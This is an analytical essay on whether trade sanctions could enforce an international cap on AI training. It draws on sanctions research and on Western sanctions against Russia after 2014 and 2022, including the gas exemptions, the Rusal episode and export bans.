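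In the second row, 206 of the 491 failed threats, or 42 percent, never led to sanctions. Not all of these were bluffs, because the main analysis counts a negotiated settlement as a failed threat. The figure also can't show how often cost was the reason. Morgan and Kobayashi didn't test whether the expected cost to the punishing state predicted its decision to impose sanctions, because in their bargaining model that decision depends on the target's costs and stakes. They did include the punishing state's trade dependence on the target, which made no clear difference.

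In a larger analysis of pairs of countries in every year from 1945 to 2005, the more a state depended on trade with another country, the more likely it was to threaten that country. This is the opposite of what self-deterrence would suggest, but it is weak evidence against it, because close trading partners have more to quarrel about and a state can't threaten to cut off trade that doesn't exist. A threat may also cover only a small amount of trade that the state could painlessly lose.

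The same data support only half of Drezner's paradox. States were more likely to threaten countries whose alliances differed from their own, as Drezner predicts for rivals. But imposed sanctions succeeded more often against such countries, whereas he predicts that rivals concede less. Neither result is a full test, because similar alliances are only a rough sign of friendship, and the data record whether a target gave in but not how much it conceded.

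Morgan and Kobayashi found almost no support for the bargaining model overall. The model predicted, for example, that targets would take threats more seriously when the punishing state's security was at stake, but those threats succeeded less often. (A breach of AI limits would probably count as a security matter.) They concluded that the two sides seem to pay very little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory assumes.

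They suggest that the theory is wrong about the costs. Companies, rather than the government, do most of the trading with the target. When the government passes a sanctions law, companies obey it, evade it, find other customers or close down. Once they have adjusted, much of the harm is over, and lifting the sanctions may not bring the old trade back.

If this is right, the punishing state takes most of its losses at the start, and keeping sanctions going costs it less than one would estimate from yearly trade figures. The target also has less reason to give in once its companies have adjusted. This would help explain why sanctions can last for decades without achieving much, although Morgan and Kobayashi offer it as a direction for research and didn't test it.

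### Cases that leave little trace

All of these statistics have a selection problem, because the recorded cases aren't a representative sample of the occasions when sanctions could have mattered.

A study that counted only imposed sanctions would miss more than half of the successes in Morgan and Kobayashi's sample, where targets gave in 227 times, 134 of them before any sanctions began. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that most successful coercion should end at the threat stage, and reports strong support for this in data on economic and regulatory disputes.

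Sanctions may deter a state even if no one threatens them. Aakre (2006) notes in *When Do (Explicit) Threats Of Sanctions Work?* that a government deciding whether to break an international norm can foresee that sanctions might follow. If this prospect deters it, there is no breach to record. If China respected an AI cap for ten years, outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether it feared American sanctions or had never wanted to exceed the cap.

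Self-deterrence is hidden in a similar way. If officials consider a sanction, decide it would cost too much and say nothing, the case never enters a dataset of threats and sanctions. Suppose a government discovers 100 breaches, of which 60 would be expensive to punish and 40 cheap. It threatens sanctions in all the cheap cases and in 5 of the expensive ones, and it imposes the sanctions whenever a threat fails. A researcher who looked only at those 45 threats would conclude that the government always keeps its word, although cost had stopped it responding to the other 55 breaches.

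Baldwin lists several sets of cases that a researcher might reasonably study. The narrowest contains only sanctions that governments used or threatened, and a wider one adds those they seriously considered. The widest includes every interaction between states in which one could have considered trying to influence the other. A test of self-deterrence must cover at least the sanctions that governments considered and dropped. Morgan and Kobayashi's analysis of pairs of countries includes years without threats, but in most of those years there was presumably no breach to punish, so it can't distinguish restraint from having no reason to act.

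The gaps bias the results in different directions. Governments may choose sanctions mainly when they expect them to succeed, which would make sanctions look more effective than they are. But Baldwin observes that many studies leave out routine trade disputes, where sanctions may be most likely to work. Kustra adds that datasets often omit standing export controls on weapons and military technology because they apply to so many countries. Those controls are among the sanctions most likely to be worth their cost, so the published success rates are a poor guide to how well they work.

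Statistics can't fill these gaps, so the best evidence on self-deterrence comes from individual cases, where memoirs and leaked documents may show which penalties officials considered and rejected.

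## The view that mutual dependence restrains both sides

The trade that makes a government reluctant to punish also gives the violator something to lose. Some analysts conclude that heavy trade between rivals could help an agreement last. A state tempted to cheat would fear for its exports, and a target would hesitate to retaliate.

The idea is older than the present trade dispute. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mutual Assured Economic Destruction* describes a RAND paper arguing that a strong American economy might be the best defence against an adventurous China, because the two countries depended so heavily on each other. China-US Focus' *From Edgy Truce to Tricky Détente* (2025) argues that both governments now recognise this danger and may settle into a lasting calm. Zichen Wang, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, told the news site Domino Theory that China's controls on minerals and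 American controls on chips create "a form of mutual deterrence neither side can ignore".

### Control of hubs

Two countries that trade heavily may still have unequal power over each other. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that global networks tend to grow lopsided, giving a few states lasting power over the rest.

Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. Each new member made it more useful to the others, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were sending 6.5 billion messages a year. A bank that dislikes SWIFT can hardly leave, because it would have to persuade thousands of other banks to leave too. SWIFT has become a hub, a point in a network through which most of the traffic passes.

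A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch others, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Withholding a chokepoint good such as refined rare earths works much like shutting others out of a hub.

The state also needs suitable laws and institutions at home. The United States and its European allies can monitor banks through SWIFT and exclude them from it, if they agree to do so. Washington can collect information from the big internet companies without anyone's consent, but when Farrell and Newman wrote, it had no domestic institutions for ordering those companies to cut off another country.

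A hub state loses much less trade by monitoring others than by excluding them, so self-deterrence should restrain monitoring less. This could help with limits on AI because a few factories make nearly all the best AI chips. A government with authority over those factories could learn a good deal about who was buying enough chips for a forbidden training run, though it might still be unwilling to stop the sales.

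A state that controls a hub has the most power over states that control none. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened to penalize foreign firms for dealing with Iran, including firms with no American presence. Those threats mattered because much of the world's finance runs through the United States, and Iran had nothing similar to withhold. China does have something to withhold, as the standoff over chips and minerals has shown. Keohane and Nye expected such imbalances to shrink as other countries filled the gaps, while Farrell and Newman think hubs resist change in the short and medium term. Both could be right about China, which has not displaced the dollar but can threaten to cut off access to a different hub.

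### Entanglement and dependence

RAND distinguishes deterrence by entanglement from the deterrence by dependence described earlier. Under entanglement, a rupture would hurt both sides, so each has a reason to avoid one. Under dependence, only one side would be badly hurt, so the other can threaten it fairly safely.

Suppose that ending trade would cost the United States and China 50 each. If China then finds other customers and builds up stocks until its own loss is only 10, the United States is as restrained as before and China hardly at all. RAND thinks that China has been moving in this direction. It lists resilience in critical industries and preparing the public for economic shocks among the elements of China's strategy, and both would lower China's losses. If the state that might cheat is the dependent one, lopsided trade helps to enforce an agreement, but if the punishing state is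 the dependent one, it protects the cheat. (Even a lopsided tie gives the weaker side some leverage, and *Collective Resilience*, an article in the journal International Security, proposes that smaller states pool theirs.)

There is some evidence that dependence restrains retaliation. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan despite Chinese threats. According to *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland 2022), China responded with large military exercises and missile launches, but its economic measures mostly targeted Taiwanese farm goods. They did not target semiconductors, and China relied on Taiwan for more than 90 percent of its high-tech chips. The choice of products suggests that Beijing was protecting its own supplies. But dependence didn't prevent the missile launches, and a visit is a much smaller provocation than cutting off a country's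 trade.

### Why expected trade matters

The European powers traded at record levels before 1914 and still went to war. They had also traded heavily for the previous thirty years, so trade alone doesn't explain the war. Copeland (1996), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, argues that leaders care more about the trade they expect in the future than about current trade. A dependent state has good reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but if it expects others to cut it off, it may fight to secure what it needs while it still can.

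Copeland later illustrated this with a country that produces 100 without trade and 110 with it. Because the country has specialised, its output falls to 85 if trade stops. It therefore has 25 at stake, the 10 it gained from trading plus the 15 it would lose in adjusting.

If the country thinks trade will continue with probability *q*, its expected output is 110*q* + 85(1 − *q*), which exceeds 100 only when *q* is above 60 percent. Below that, the country would have been better off never trading, but it can't undo its specialisation quickly.

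The same reasoning applies to a state deciding whether to violate an AI agreement. A trade penalty can only take away trade that the state would otherwise have kept, so the expected penalty in the earlier formula must be multiplied by the probability that trade would otherwise continue.

The chances of detection and of a response are again 80 and 90 percent, and the harm is Copeland's 25 units. If the state is 95 percent sure that trade will continue as long as it complies, its expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 25, or about 17. If it puts that chance at 20 percent, the expected penalty is 3.6. A state that stood to gain 10 from cheating would comply in the first case and cheat in the second, and it would have a reason to cheat soon, while it could still buy chips to train the forbidden model.

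Kustra's model implies that a threat fails if the punishing state would impose the sanction whatever the target does. Copeland's argument extends this problem to every other reason for expecting trade to end, such as a tariff dispute or a long-term American policy of buying less from China. Washington could carry out every threat and still deter very little if Beijing expected most of the trade to disappear anyway.

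The expectation that trade will grow can also restrain a state that trades very little now. Copeland attributes the improvements in US–Soviet relations in 1971–73 and the late 1980s partly to American signals that trade would soon grow. A believable promise of future chip sales might give China a reason to respect a cap, although the promise would have less influence if Chinese companies preferred to build their own chips.

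Copeland examines forty periods of crisis and war between 1790 and 1991 and finds support for the theory in about 87 percent of the cases tested. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), Benjamin Fordham objects that every period studied ended in a crisis or a war. That leaves out long peaceful relationships, such as the one between the United States and Britain after 1896, in which trade may have done the most good.

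Patrick Shea questions one of the central cases, Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. He asks why, if expectations drove the decision, Japan attacked only after Washington had cut off its oil. Copeland replies that Japan first tried three rounds of diplomacy and turned decisively to war in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not relent. This is a fair answer, but it shows how hard it is to determine when an expectation formed.

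All of these cases concern war, and exceeding a computing cap is a much smaller step. Still, the formula assumes only that a state won't give up much to protect trade it already expects to lose, so it doesn't depend on Copeland's reading of 1914 or 1941.

### A violator who moves first

Mutual dependence discourages states from disrupting trade, but a state can breach an AI cap without doing so. A Chinese data centre could train a forbidden model while trade with the United States continued as normal. Trade would suffer only once Washington responded, so the government trying to enforce the agreement would have to start the economic conflict.

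Comparisons with nuclear weapons tend to hide the difference between deterring an attack and enforcing a limit. The Takshashila Institution's *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (2026) compares the growth of China's economic weapons with its slow progress towards a nuclear force that could survive an attack and strike back. Such a force may deter a nuclear attack, but it doesn't stop a rival from building one more missile than a treaty allows, and an AI cap is much more like that treaty limit.

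The same difficulty arises in research on war. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) note that if trade makes fighting more expensive for one side, its enemy may become more willing to escalate. On balance, trade could then make war either more or less likely.

More trade can make an agreement weaker. For example, suppose a violator would gain 10 by cheating, inspectors always catch cheating, and stopping the breach is worth 15 to the punishing state. The only penalty is to end trade, which costs both sides the same amount.

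| Cost to each side of ending trade | Does the punishing state act? | Does the violator cheat? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes, because 15 is more than 8 | Yes, because it gains 10 and loses 8 |
| 12 | Yes, because 15 is more than 12 | No, because it would gain 10 and lose 12 |
| 25 | No, because 15 is less than 25 | Yes, because it expects no penalty |

The agreement holds only in the middle row, because with less trade the penalty is too weak to matter and with more trade nobody would impose it. Real governments can choose smaller penalties and can't be sure what the other side will do, so the boundaries would be much less sharp. But the example still counts against the idea that more trade always means more restraint.

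Small breaches are harder still to punish. *China’s Grey-Zone and Geoeconomic Coercion Below the Threshold of Conflict*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that Beijing changes the strategic situation in small steps, none of which would justify a decisive reaction. A country could exceed a computing cap in the same way, slightly at first and then slightly more. If each of ten steps did the United States 4 units of harm, and imposing a penalty did it 15, no single step would seem worth punishing, although together the steps would do 40 units of harm.

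Washington could avoid this trap by considering all ten steps together. If a penalty after the first step prevented the other nine, Washington would lose 15 to avoid losing 36. But officials would have to be confident that nine more steps were coming and that the penalty would stop them, and after one small breach they might have little evidence of either.

### Why a stable truce is weak evidence

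The trade truce is the best current evidence that mutual dependence produces restraint. On 30 October 2025 the United States and China agreed to suspend several tariffs and export controls. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reported a two-month extension in September 2026. Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reported that China formally extended its pause on rare earth controls in November.

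The truce has lasted for more than a year, which suggests that both governments prefer it to another round of tariffs. But Porter (2026) argues in *The trade war with China is not over* that neither government has built the mutual assurances that could prevent new hostilities, and that both are trying to gain the upper hand for the next round.

Even a durable trade truce would be little evidence of whether the two countries could enforce an AI cap. If the United States raises a tariff, China will know at once and can raise its own the next day. Both can lower their tariffs when the truce resumes. A forbidden training run may stay hidden for months, and getting rid of every copy of a model is much harder than lowering a tariff. The United States also can't respond to a Chinese violation in kind, because training its own forbidden model would mean abandoning the cap.

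The truce might even discourage enforcement. Amanda Hsiao of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Domino Theory that Beijing would probably respond to any further American restrictions on technology exports. If Washington withheld chips to punish a breach, it would risk the truce as well as the chip sales.

### What a violator still risks

A breach could damage the violator's trade even if no government imposed a penalty. Foreign companies might decide that China had become a riskier place to invest, and governments might pay for new suppliers. Copeland calls the resulting cycle a trade-security spiral, in which distrust leads states to depend less on each other, which creates more distrust. Self-deterrence does less to prevent this harm than to prevent a deliberate trade ban, because each company or ministry can make its own small adjustment.

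The earlier numbers can be used to estimate how much this could add. If a response is only 20 percent likely, a state that is otherwise 95 percent sure of keeping its trade faces an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.95 × 25, or 3.8. Suppose a breach that inspectors detect but nobody punishes still lowers the chance of continued trade from 95 to 75 percent. The violator then loses an expected 0.2 × 25, or 5. This happens 64 percent of the time, so it adds 3.2 to the expected penalty. The total of 7 would deter a state that stood to gain 5 from cheating, but not one that stood to gain 10.

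This assumes that companies and foreign governments learn of the breach and take it seriously. A government that wanted to protect its trade might keep the inspectors' findings quiet or call the breach a technical matter, and the spiral might never start.

China probably also expects trade to continue in some goods more than in others. After years of American controls, it has little reason to count on buying the best foreign chips, so the threat of losing them may not deter it much, though withholding them could still slow its AI training. It has more reason to expect continued sales of ordinary manufactured goods and so has more to lose there, but that is also the trade American shops and importers would least like to interrupt.

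## Sanctions on Russia after 2014: how expected costs shaped the punishment

Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in February and March 2014. At the time, it supplied about a third of the European Union's energy imports, so the governments with the most reason to punish it also had a lot to lose. Some of the letters and briefing papers officials wrote that year became public, and they show which penalties governments set aside and, in one case, why.

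### From travel bans to sanctions on whole industries

The first sanctions hardly affected trade. On 17 March the EU froze the assets of a short list of people and banned them from entering, and the United States took similar steps. Both lengthened their lists in the spring and threatened sectoral sanctions, which restrict whole industries instead of named people and companies. According to The Moscow Times' *EU Drags Feet On Tougher Russia Sanctions* (2014), European governments struggled to agree on sectoral sanctions, partly because they feared that lost trade or Russian retaliation would hurt some countries more than others.

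On 17 July a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over a part of eastern Ukraine held by Russian-backed separatists, killing all 298 people on board. The EU adopted sectoral sanctions two weeks later (The Moscow Times, *EU Hits Russia With Harshest Sanctions Yet Over Ukraine*, 2014) and extended them in September.

| Date in 2014 | Main measures | What they spared |
|---|---|---|
| From 17 March | EU and US travel bans and asset freezes | Nearly all trade and finance |
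| 16 July | US limits on new financing for some Russian banks and energy companies | Gazprom, the state gas company |
| 31 July | EU ban on buying long-term debt or shares of large state banks, on new arms deals, and on equipment for deep-water, Arctic and shale oil | Gas equipment, existing arms contracts, all purchases of Russian oil and gas |
| 12 September | EU limits on borrowing by the largest oil companies, and on drilling services for the same kinds of oil project | Gas and Gazprom |

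The best evidence that cost shaped these measures is a letter to EU leaders from Herman Van Rompuy, who chaired their meetings. The Moscow Times' *EU Reaches Initial Deal on Russia Sanctions, Spares Gas* (2014) quotes the letter, in which he wrote that the limits on technology would affect only the oil industry "in view of the need to preserve EU energy security". He also wrote that the whole package should hurt Russia badly and have only a "moderate effect" on the EU. Officials rarely give their own side's needs so plainly as the reason for an exemption.

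Europe could buy oil from other countries fairly easily, but gas came through fixed pipelines and was much harder to replace. One analyst quoted in *EU Energy Sanctions Only Painful on Paper* (Panin, 2014) thought Gazprom could also have responded to sanctions by raising its prices.

In September the EU wrote the exemption into a rule. The Moscow Times' *EU Sanctions List to Include Top Russian Oil Companies, Diplomat Says* (2014) reported that the limits on borrowing would apply to state companies with turnover above 1 trillion roubles (about $27 billion) that earned at least half of it from oil. Gazprom easily met the turnover threshold but earned most of its money from gas. The rule therefore covered its oil subsidiary, Gazprom Neft, but not Gazprom itself.

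Governments protected other trade too. France kept a €1.2 billion contract to build two helicopter carriers for the Russian navy. Britain openly criticised France for this but still had 251 licences for arms exports to Russia, worth about £132 million, according to RUSI's *The Ball Back in Putin's Court*. The Moscow Times' *Draft EU Sanctions Target State-Owned Russian Banks* (2014) reported that officials tried to spread the burden across German technology, British finance and French arms sales. All 28 EU members had to agree, so each measure had to be tolerable to the country it would hurt most, whose losses could be far above the EU average.

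The gas exemption probably mattered less to Russia's income than the attention it received suggests. Oil sales brought the Russian state about $191 billion a year and gas only $28 billion, according to figures from President Putin that a witness quoted to a British parliamentary committee. The EU kept buying both. Its oil sanctions affected only new, hard-to-develop fields that would take years to produce oil, and the Reuters columnist John Kemp dismissed them in *EU energy restrictions on Russia are mostly "sanctions theatre"*.

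The Brussels think tank Bruegel suggested that Europe could impose a much harsher sanction by no longer buying any Russian gas. It estimated that this would cost Russia about $70 billion a year, although its own volume and price figures give only about $46 billion. It admitted that Europe might not be able to replace all the gas at a reasonable price.

### What the British documents show

On 3 March 2014 a photographer took a picture of a briefing paper that an official was carrying into Downing Street. According to BBC's *Ukraine*, officials had written in it that Britain should not, "for now", support trade sanctions or close London's financial centre to Russians, though they did consider travel bans.

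The photograph proves that officials had advised against two of Britain's most powerful penalties before the EU had imposed anything, but none of the published lines gives a reason. The Guardian's *UK seeking to ensure Russia sanctions do not harm City of London* (2014) concluded that officials feared for the City, Britain's financial centre, which is a natural inference but unproven by the photograph. Officials also wanted to keep specific threats for private messages, which fits the government's explanation that it was leaving Russia a way to back down.

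Gulf News' *UK says options remain ‘open’ on Russia after document leak* reports that sources in Downing Street had confirmed that the paper was policy. Reuters' *Britain says leaked document no guide to possible Russian sanctions* (2014) reports that the government later warned against treating it as policy. The words "for now" may partly reconcile the two accounts. In July Britain agreed to shut Russian state banks out of long-term borrowing in the EU, including in London.

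If officials did fear for the City, they may have overestimated the danger. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), taken on 6 May, the analyst Raoul Ruparel called such fears overblown. British banks had about $19 billion at stake in Russia, while French banks had $51 billion. Britain's exports of financial, business and insurance services to Russia were £1.2 billion in 2012, only 1 percent of its total exports of such services. Gary Campkin of TheCityUK, a lobby group for the financial industry, disagreed, but he mostly talked about business that its members hoped to win.

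Ruparel's figures suggest that the British economy could have borne financial sanctions without much trouble, though Ruparel accepted that they would hit some firms hard. The figures can't show what ministers believed in March, two months earlier.

In 2016 the Foreign Office released some of its correspondence with such firms, including BP, which owned almost a fifth of Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company. The messages in the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Digest of Responses* show that BP asked for a meeting on 17 July 2014, the day after the new American sanctions. Its representatives met officials the next day and again on 31 July, when the EU adopted its own package. In early September, while negotiators in Brussels worked on the next round, BP arranged another meeting and offered to explain where the oil and gas industry stood.

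These messages show that BP could reach officials quickly while they were still making policy, but not that it changed anything. The Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *FOI release* (2016) explains that the government withheld passages to protect international relations and commercial interests. Much of the remaining text is about what the rules meant and how to obey them. The messages also came too late to explain the March briefing paper, since the earliest from BP dates from July and those from TheCityUK date from January 2015.

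In 2018, after Russian agents used a nerve agent in Salisbury, at least one critic thought Britain was still giving trade too much weight. In *Managed Confrontation*, Allan (2018) urged the government to put security clearly ahead of its economic interests.

### What the sanctions cost the countries that imposed them

Crozet and Hinz (2020), in *Friendly fire*, estimate that the dispute reduced the exports of the 37 countries that imposed sanctions by $42 billion in 2014 and 2015, or 0.3 percent of their total exports. Russia lost an estimated $53 billion, or 7.4 percent. The two sides lost similar amounts in dollars, but Russia's loss was about 25 times as large relative to its exports.

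An earlier draft, Crozet and Hinz (2017), sets out the method in full. It uses monthly trade data for Russia, the 37 countries and 40 other large exporters. The model predicts trade between two countries from the seller's total exports, the buyer's total imports, and how easily the two normally trade. Crozet and Hinz used it to calculate what trade would have been without the dispute, and counted the shortfall as lost trade.

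Russia's economy was also in trouble, so it would have imported less anyway. The model accounts for this using data from countries that had imposed no sanctions, whose exports to Russia also fell in early 2015. A comparison of two neighbours, Germany and Switzerland, supports the results. In August 2014 Russia banned many foods from the sanctioning countries but exempted Switzerland. German sales of the banned foods to Russia collapsed, while Swiss sales hardly changed.

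Before August, public discussion of costs was often about how Russia might retaliate. The Moscow Times' *Russian Food Import Ban Could Cost EU 5 Billion Euros a Year* (2014) reported that the food ban covered goods worth €5.1 billion in EU exports in 2013. Yet Crozet and Hinz found that most of the West's loss came from goods that Russia had not banned. The draft put the total loss slightly higher, at $44 billion, and banned foods made up only 9 percent of it. They had also left out arms, oil equipment and other goods that Western governments restricted, so most of the lost trade was in goods that both sides still allowed.

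To find out why this trade fell, they examined the customs records of 5,746 French firms. They compared each firm's sales of a product in Russia with its sales of the same product in other countries, mostly in eastern and northern Europe. Consumer goods and famous luxury brands did no worse than other products, though a Russian consumer boycott of the West should have hurt them most. The value of sales fell further for products whose exporters often rely on letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay sellers once they prove that they have met the terms of the contract.

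Suppose a French company agrees to sell a packing machine to a Russian factory, but won't ship it without a letter of credit, a promise of payment from the factory's bank. Sanctions have cut that bank off from long-term European funding, so it charges more for the letter. The French company's own bank isn't sure it can legally deal with the Russian one, so it delays. The sale falls through even though selling packing machines to Russia is still legal. Such confusion was common enough that in December 2014 the European Commission published guidance confirming that banks could still process payments and issue letters of credit.

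"Friendly fire", the name Crozet and Hinz give to this loss, makes it sound more self-inflicted than it was. French sales of unbanned goods were already 14 percent below normal in the three months before any sanctions, when protests were bringing down Ukraine's government. They were 19 percent below normal from March to July and 22 percent below from August to December. Almost two-thirds of the final drop had therefore appeared before the first sanction, and the fighting in Ukraine may explain some of the rest. Still, products that depend on letters of credit did measurably worse than others only after March, so sanctions probably did add to the loss. (The data on letters of credit come from Turkey, because Crozet and Hinz had none for Russia.)

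The loss was also very uneven. In the draft, Germany bore almost 40 percent of the West's lost exports and the United States 0.6 percent. This fits European diplomats' explanation in The Moscow Times' *EU Agrees Preliminary Deal to Expand Sanctions List Over Ukraine* (2014) that the EU couldn't be as tough as Washington because doing so might push its weak economies back into recession.

That fear may have been reasonable even though the loss was only 0.3 percent of exports. The loss was small partly because governments had exempted the trade they most needed. The estimate also covers only exports, while the main danger for Europe was losing imported gas, so it is a poor guide to what a real break over gas would have cost.

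### Rusal, a sanction with too few exemptions

In 2018 the United States imposed a much harsher sanction without first limiting the damage, and soon had to soften it. On 6 April the Treasury Department blocked the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska and the companies he controlled from dealing with Americans. It also threatened to sanction foreigners who did significant business with them. One of the companies was Rusal, which made about 6 percent of the world's aluminium.

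Traders and banks stopped dealing with Rusal almost at once, and the price of aluminium rose by as much as 30 percent in two weeks. European manufacturers were especially worried because Rusal owned a large refinery in Ireland that supplied smelters elsewhere in Europe with alumina, the powder used to make aluminium. On 23 April the Treasury gave companies five more months to end their dealings with Rusal and said that it might lift the sanctions if Deripaska gave up control. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said the Treasury granted the extension because of the effect on America's partners and allies. Aluminium prices fell sharply that day.

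The Treasury postponed the deadline several more times and removed Rusal from the sanctions list in January 2019. By then Deripaska had agreed to cut his stake in Rusal's parent company from about 70 percent to below 45 percent. He remained under sanctions himself. The House of Representatives voted 362 to 53 against lifting the sanctions on his companies, but a similar motion in the Senate fell three votes short of the 60 it needed.

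The Treasury could fairly call this a success, because it had weakened Deripaska's hold on the company. But cost probably mattered more at first, since the Treasury granted the extension before Deripaska had agreed to give up anything. Critics suspected that the Trump administration was simply soft on Russia, but that wouldn't explain why it had sanctioned Rusal at all.

In the Rusal case, unlike the gas exemption, officials seem to have discovered the cost only after imposing the sanctions. A government may therefore start out willing to punish and back down within weeks. This would be more likely with China, which makes more than half of the world's aluminium and is a large supplier of many other goods whose importance officials might not notice until prices jumped.

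### Other explanations for mild sanctions

Doubt about the facts, and not just expected costs, probably helps to explain why Western governments were slow to sanction Russia in 2014. Ruparel told the Treasury Committee in May that EU members didn't even agree on what Russia was doing in eastern Ukraine. But such doubt can't explain why the EU later restricted oil technology and spared gas technology, since the evidence against Russia was the same for both.

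A more serious rival explanation is that officials doubted harsher measures would work. Roger Munnings, who chaired the Russo-British Chamber of Commerce, told the same committee that Russians might rally round Putin under pressure. The chamber's members did business in Russia, so he had a reason to think so. *The New Deterrent*, a later report on the sanctions, judged that a SWIFT ban would probably be counterproductive and that more energy sanctions would achieve less than some other steps. Officials who shared these views might have chosen mild sanctions even if harsher ones had cost them nothing. But Van Rompuy's letter justifies the gas exemption by Europe's energy needs, not by doubts about how much gas sanctions would affect Russia.

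Officials may not have thought the July package was mild. EUobserver's *Multi-billion losses expected from Russia sanctions* reports an EU source's estimate that it would cost Russia €75 billion in 2015, or 4.8 percent of its national income. Sparing the gas trade was still self-deterrence, but it was fairly sensible if governments could do that much harm and keep their gas.

American officials gave another reason for restraint. According to CBS News' *Obama escalates economic sanctions against Russia*, they were saving a complete cut-off of Russian industries in case Russia launched a full-scale invasion. This may have worked for a time. Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024) think the first sanctions probably helped persuade Russia not to advance farther in 2014, because it was unprepared for the financial sanctions that might have followed. But cost probably played a part in this restraint too,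 since President Obama said in remarks published by The White House that the July sanctions were designed to limit harm to American and allied companies.

Exposure to Russia also doesn't explain which countries wanted sanctions. Poland and the Baltic states traded heavily with Russia but were among the keenest on sanctions, while Spain, Italy and Greece were more reluctant. Ruparel attributed the eastern countries' view mostly to fear for their own security. On this account, they expected to lose more from sanctions than many other members did, but also to gain more.

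The change after MH17 supports the same conclusion. Trade with Russia was worth as much to Europe in late July as it had been in June, but the deaths made doing nothing much harder to defend. By the start of September, Chancellor Angela Merkel was arguing that letting a country move borders by force would do harm too, as The Moscow Times (2014) reported. Even so, the EU did not sanction Russian gas that year. Europe seems to have acted when the stakes rose, while leaving alone the trade that would have cost it most to lose. A data centre that exceeded an AI cap would kill nobody, so governments might well respond as they did in the spring of 2014, with gestures and long negotiations.

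Russia had some grounds for expecting no more than that. John Lough of Chatham House, a London think tank, told the Treasury Committee that business with Europe had returned to normal within months of Russia's 2008 war with Georgia. In Lough's view, Russians concluded that Europe needed their gas and would keep buying it. At the same hearing, Ruparel agreed that serious EU sanctions were "highly unlikely". Twelve weeks later, the EU agreed to impose them. If Russia's forecast in May was similar to Ruparel's, the threat of sectoral sanctions can't have restrained Russia much that spring.

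## Sanctions on Russia after 2022: whether a graver breach overrode the costs

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine, President Joe Biden said the rest of Europe did not want to remove Russian banks from SWIFT. Two days later the European Commission, the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Italy announced that they would remove several of them and stop Russia's central bank from using its foreign reserves. In 2014, the EU had taken about five months to agree on much milder sanctions.

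The reserves freeze was the harsher measure. Central banks hold foreign currency to support their own currency and pay for imports in a crisis. Russia had saved about $640 billion, and from 28 February it could not use roughly $300 billion of that. The United States also restricted sales to Russia of chips, computers and aircraft parts, including foreign products made with American technology, and more than thirty countries adopted similar controls. Gerard DiPippo's *Deterrence First*, a CSIS paper from later that year, calls these the most comprehensive sanctions on a major economy in more than seventy years.

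Russia supplied about 45 percent of the EU's imported gas in 2021, so Europe still had a great deal to lose from a break. But the breach was far worse than in 2014, and governments accepted economic costs that they had refused before, though much more readily for some goods than for others.

### What the export bans cost and achieved

The EU extended its export bans in stages, adopting 19 packages of sanctions by December 2025. *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention* (Lefebvre, 2026) counts more than 2,100 banned products, which made up about 60 percent of the EU's pre-war exports to Russia. The EU exempted some existing contracts and set price thresholds for some goods. Lefebvre sees the gradual schedule as an attempt to limit the damage to Europe's economies.

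For France, at least, the damage was small. The banned goods had made up only 0.8 percent of French exports in 2021, though the share was higher in a few places, reaching 6 percent in Haute-Garonne, where France builds aircraft. The bans affected 2,436 French firms, most of which sold far more elsewhere.

FIW's *Macroeconomic Costs of Russia Sanctions*, an Austrian analysis, finds a similar imbalance for whole economies. It estimates how much the sanctions reduced trade in each group of goods, then enters those reductions into a model of world trade, holding all else constant. In the model, the sanctions lower long-run output by 7.9 percent in Russia, 0.21 percent in the EU and 0.26 percent in Germany. These figures cover lasting losses, so they leave out much of the 2022 energy shock. Like the export losses after 2014, they also reflect a decision to spare most of the gas trade.

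The bans did not stop Russia from getting what it needed. CSIS reported in 2022 that Russia was struggling to build tanks because it lacked imported parts. But by 2023, according to Lefebvre, China supplied more than 60 percent of Russia's imports of the banned goods, most of which had come from the EU before. Russia's purchases from new suppliers more than made up for what it had lost in nearly two-thirds of the fifty products that governments had singled out as strategic, which included chips and navigation equipment.

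Russia paid more for these goods, though. Lefebvre compared what each country charged Russia for a product with what it charged everyone else. By 2023 the gap had widened by more than 20 percent on average, and by about 40 percent for the fifty strategic products. Higher transport and insurance costs explain only about 3 percentage points of this. The main reason seems to be that the remaining sellers had less competition and raised their margins.

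The bans constrained Russia by making the war more expensive, but they did not make it impossible. Withholding AI chips might constrain China more, because China could not simply buy the best ones from another large producer. Resellers would still be a concern, since Lefebvre finds signs that Armenia and Uzbekistan passed some strategic Western goods on to Russia.

### How energy escaped

Biden also said on 24 February that the United States had designed its sanctions so that energy payments could continue. The Treasury Department licensed such payments through sanctioned Russian banks and kept renewing the licence until March 2025. When the EU removed seven banks from SWIFT, it spared Gazprombank and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, because European companies paid for oil and gas through them. Sberbank lost its access in June 2022.

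| Measure | Start | What it spared |
|---|---|---|
| EU removal of seven banks from SWIFT | 12 March 2022 | Sberbank and Gazprombank |
| EU ban on Russian coal | August 2022 | Nothing after a four-month transition |
| EU ban on crude oil arriving by sea | 5 December 2022 | Pipeline oil for Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic |
| Western price cap on crude oil sold to other countries | 5 December 2022 | Shipments sold at $60 a barrel or less |
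| EU ban on refined oil products arriving by sea | 5 February 2023 | Fuel that other countries refined from Russian crude |
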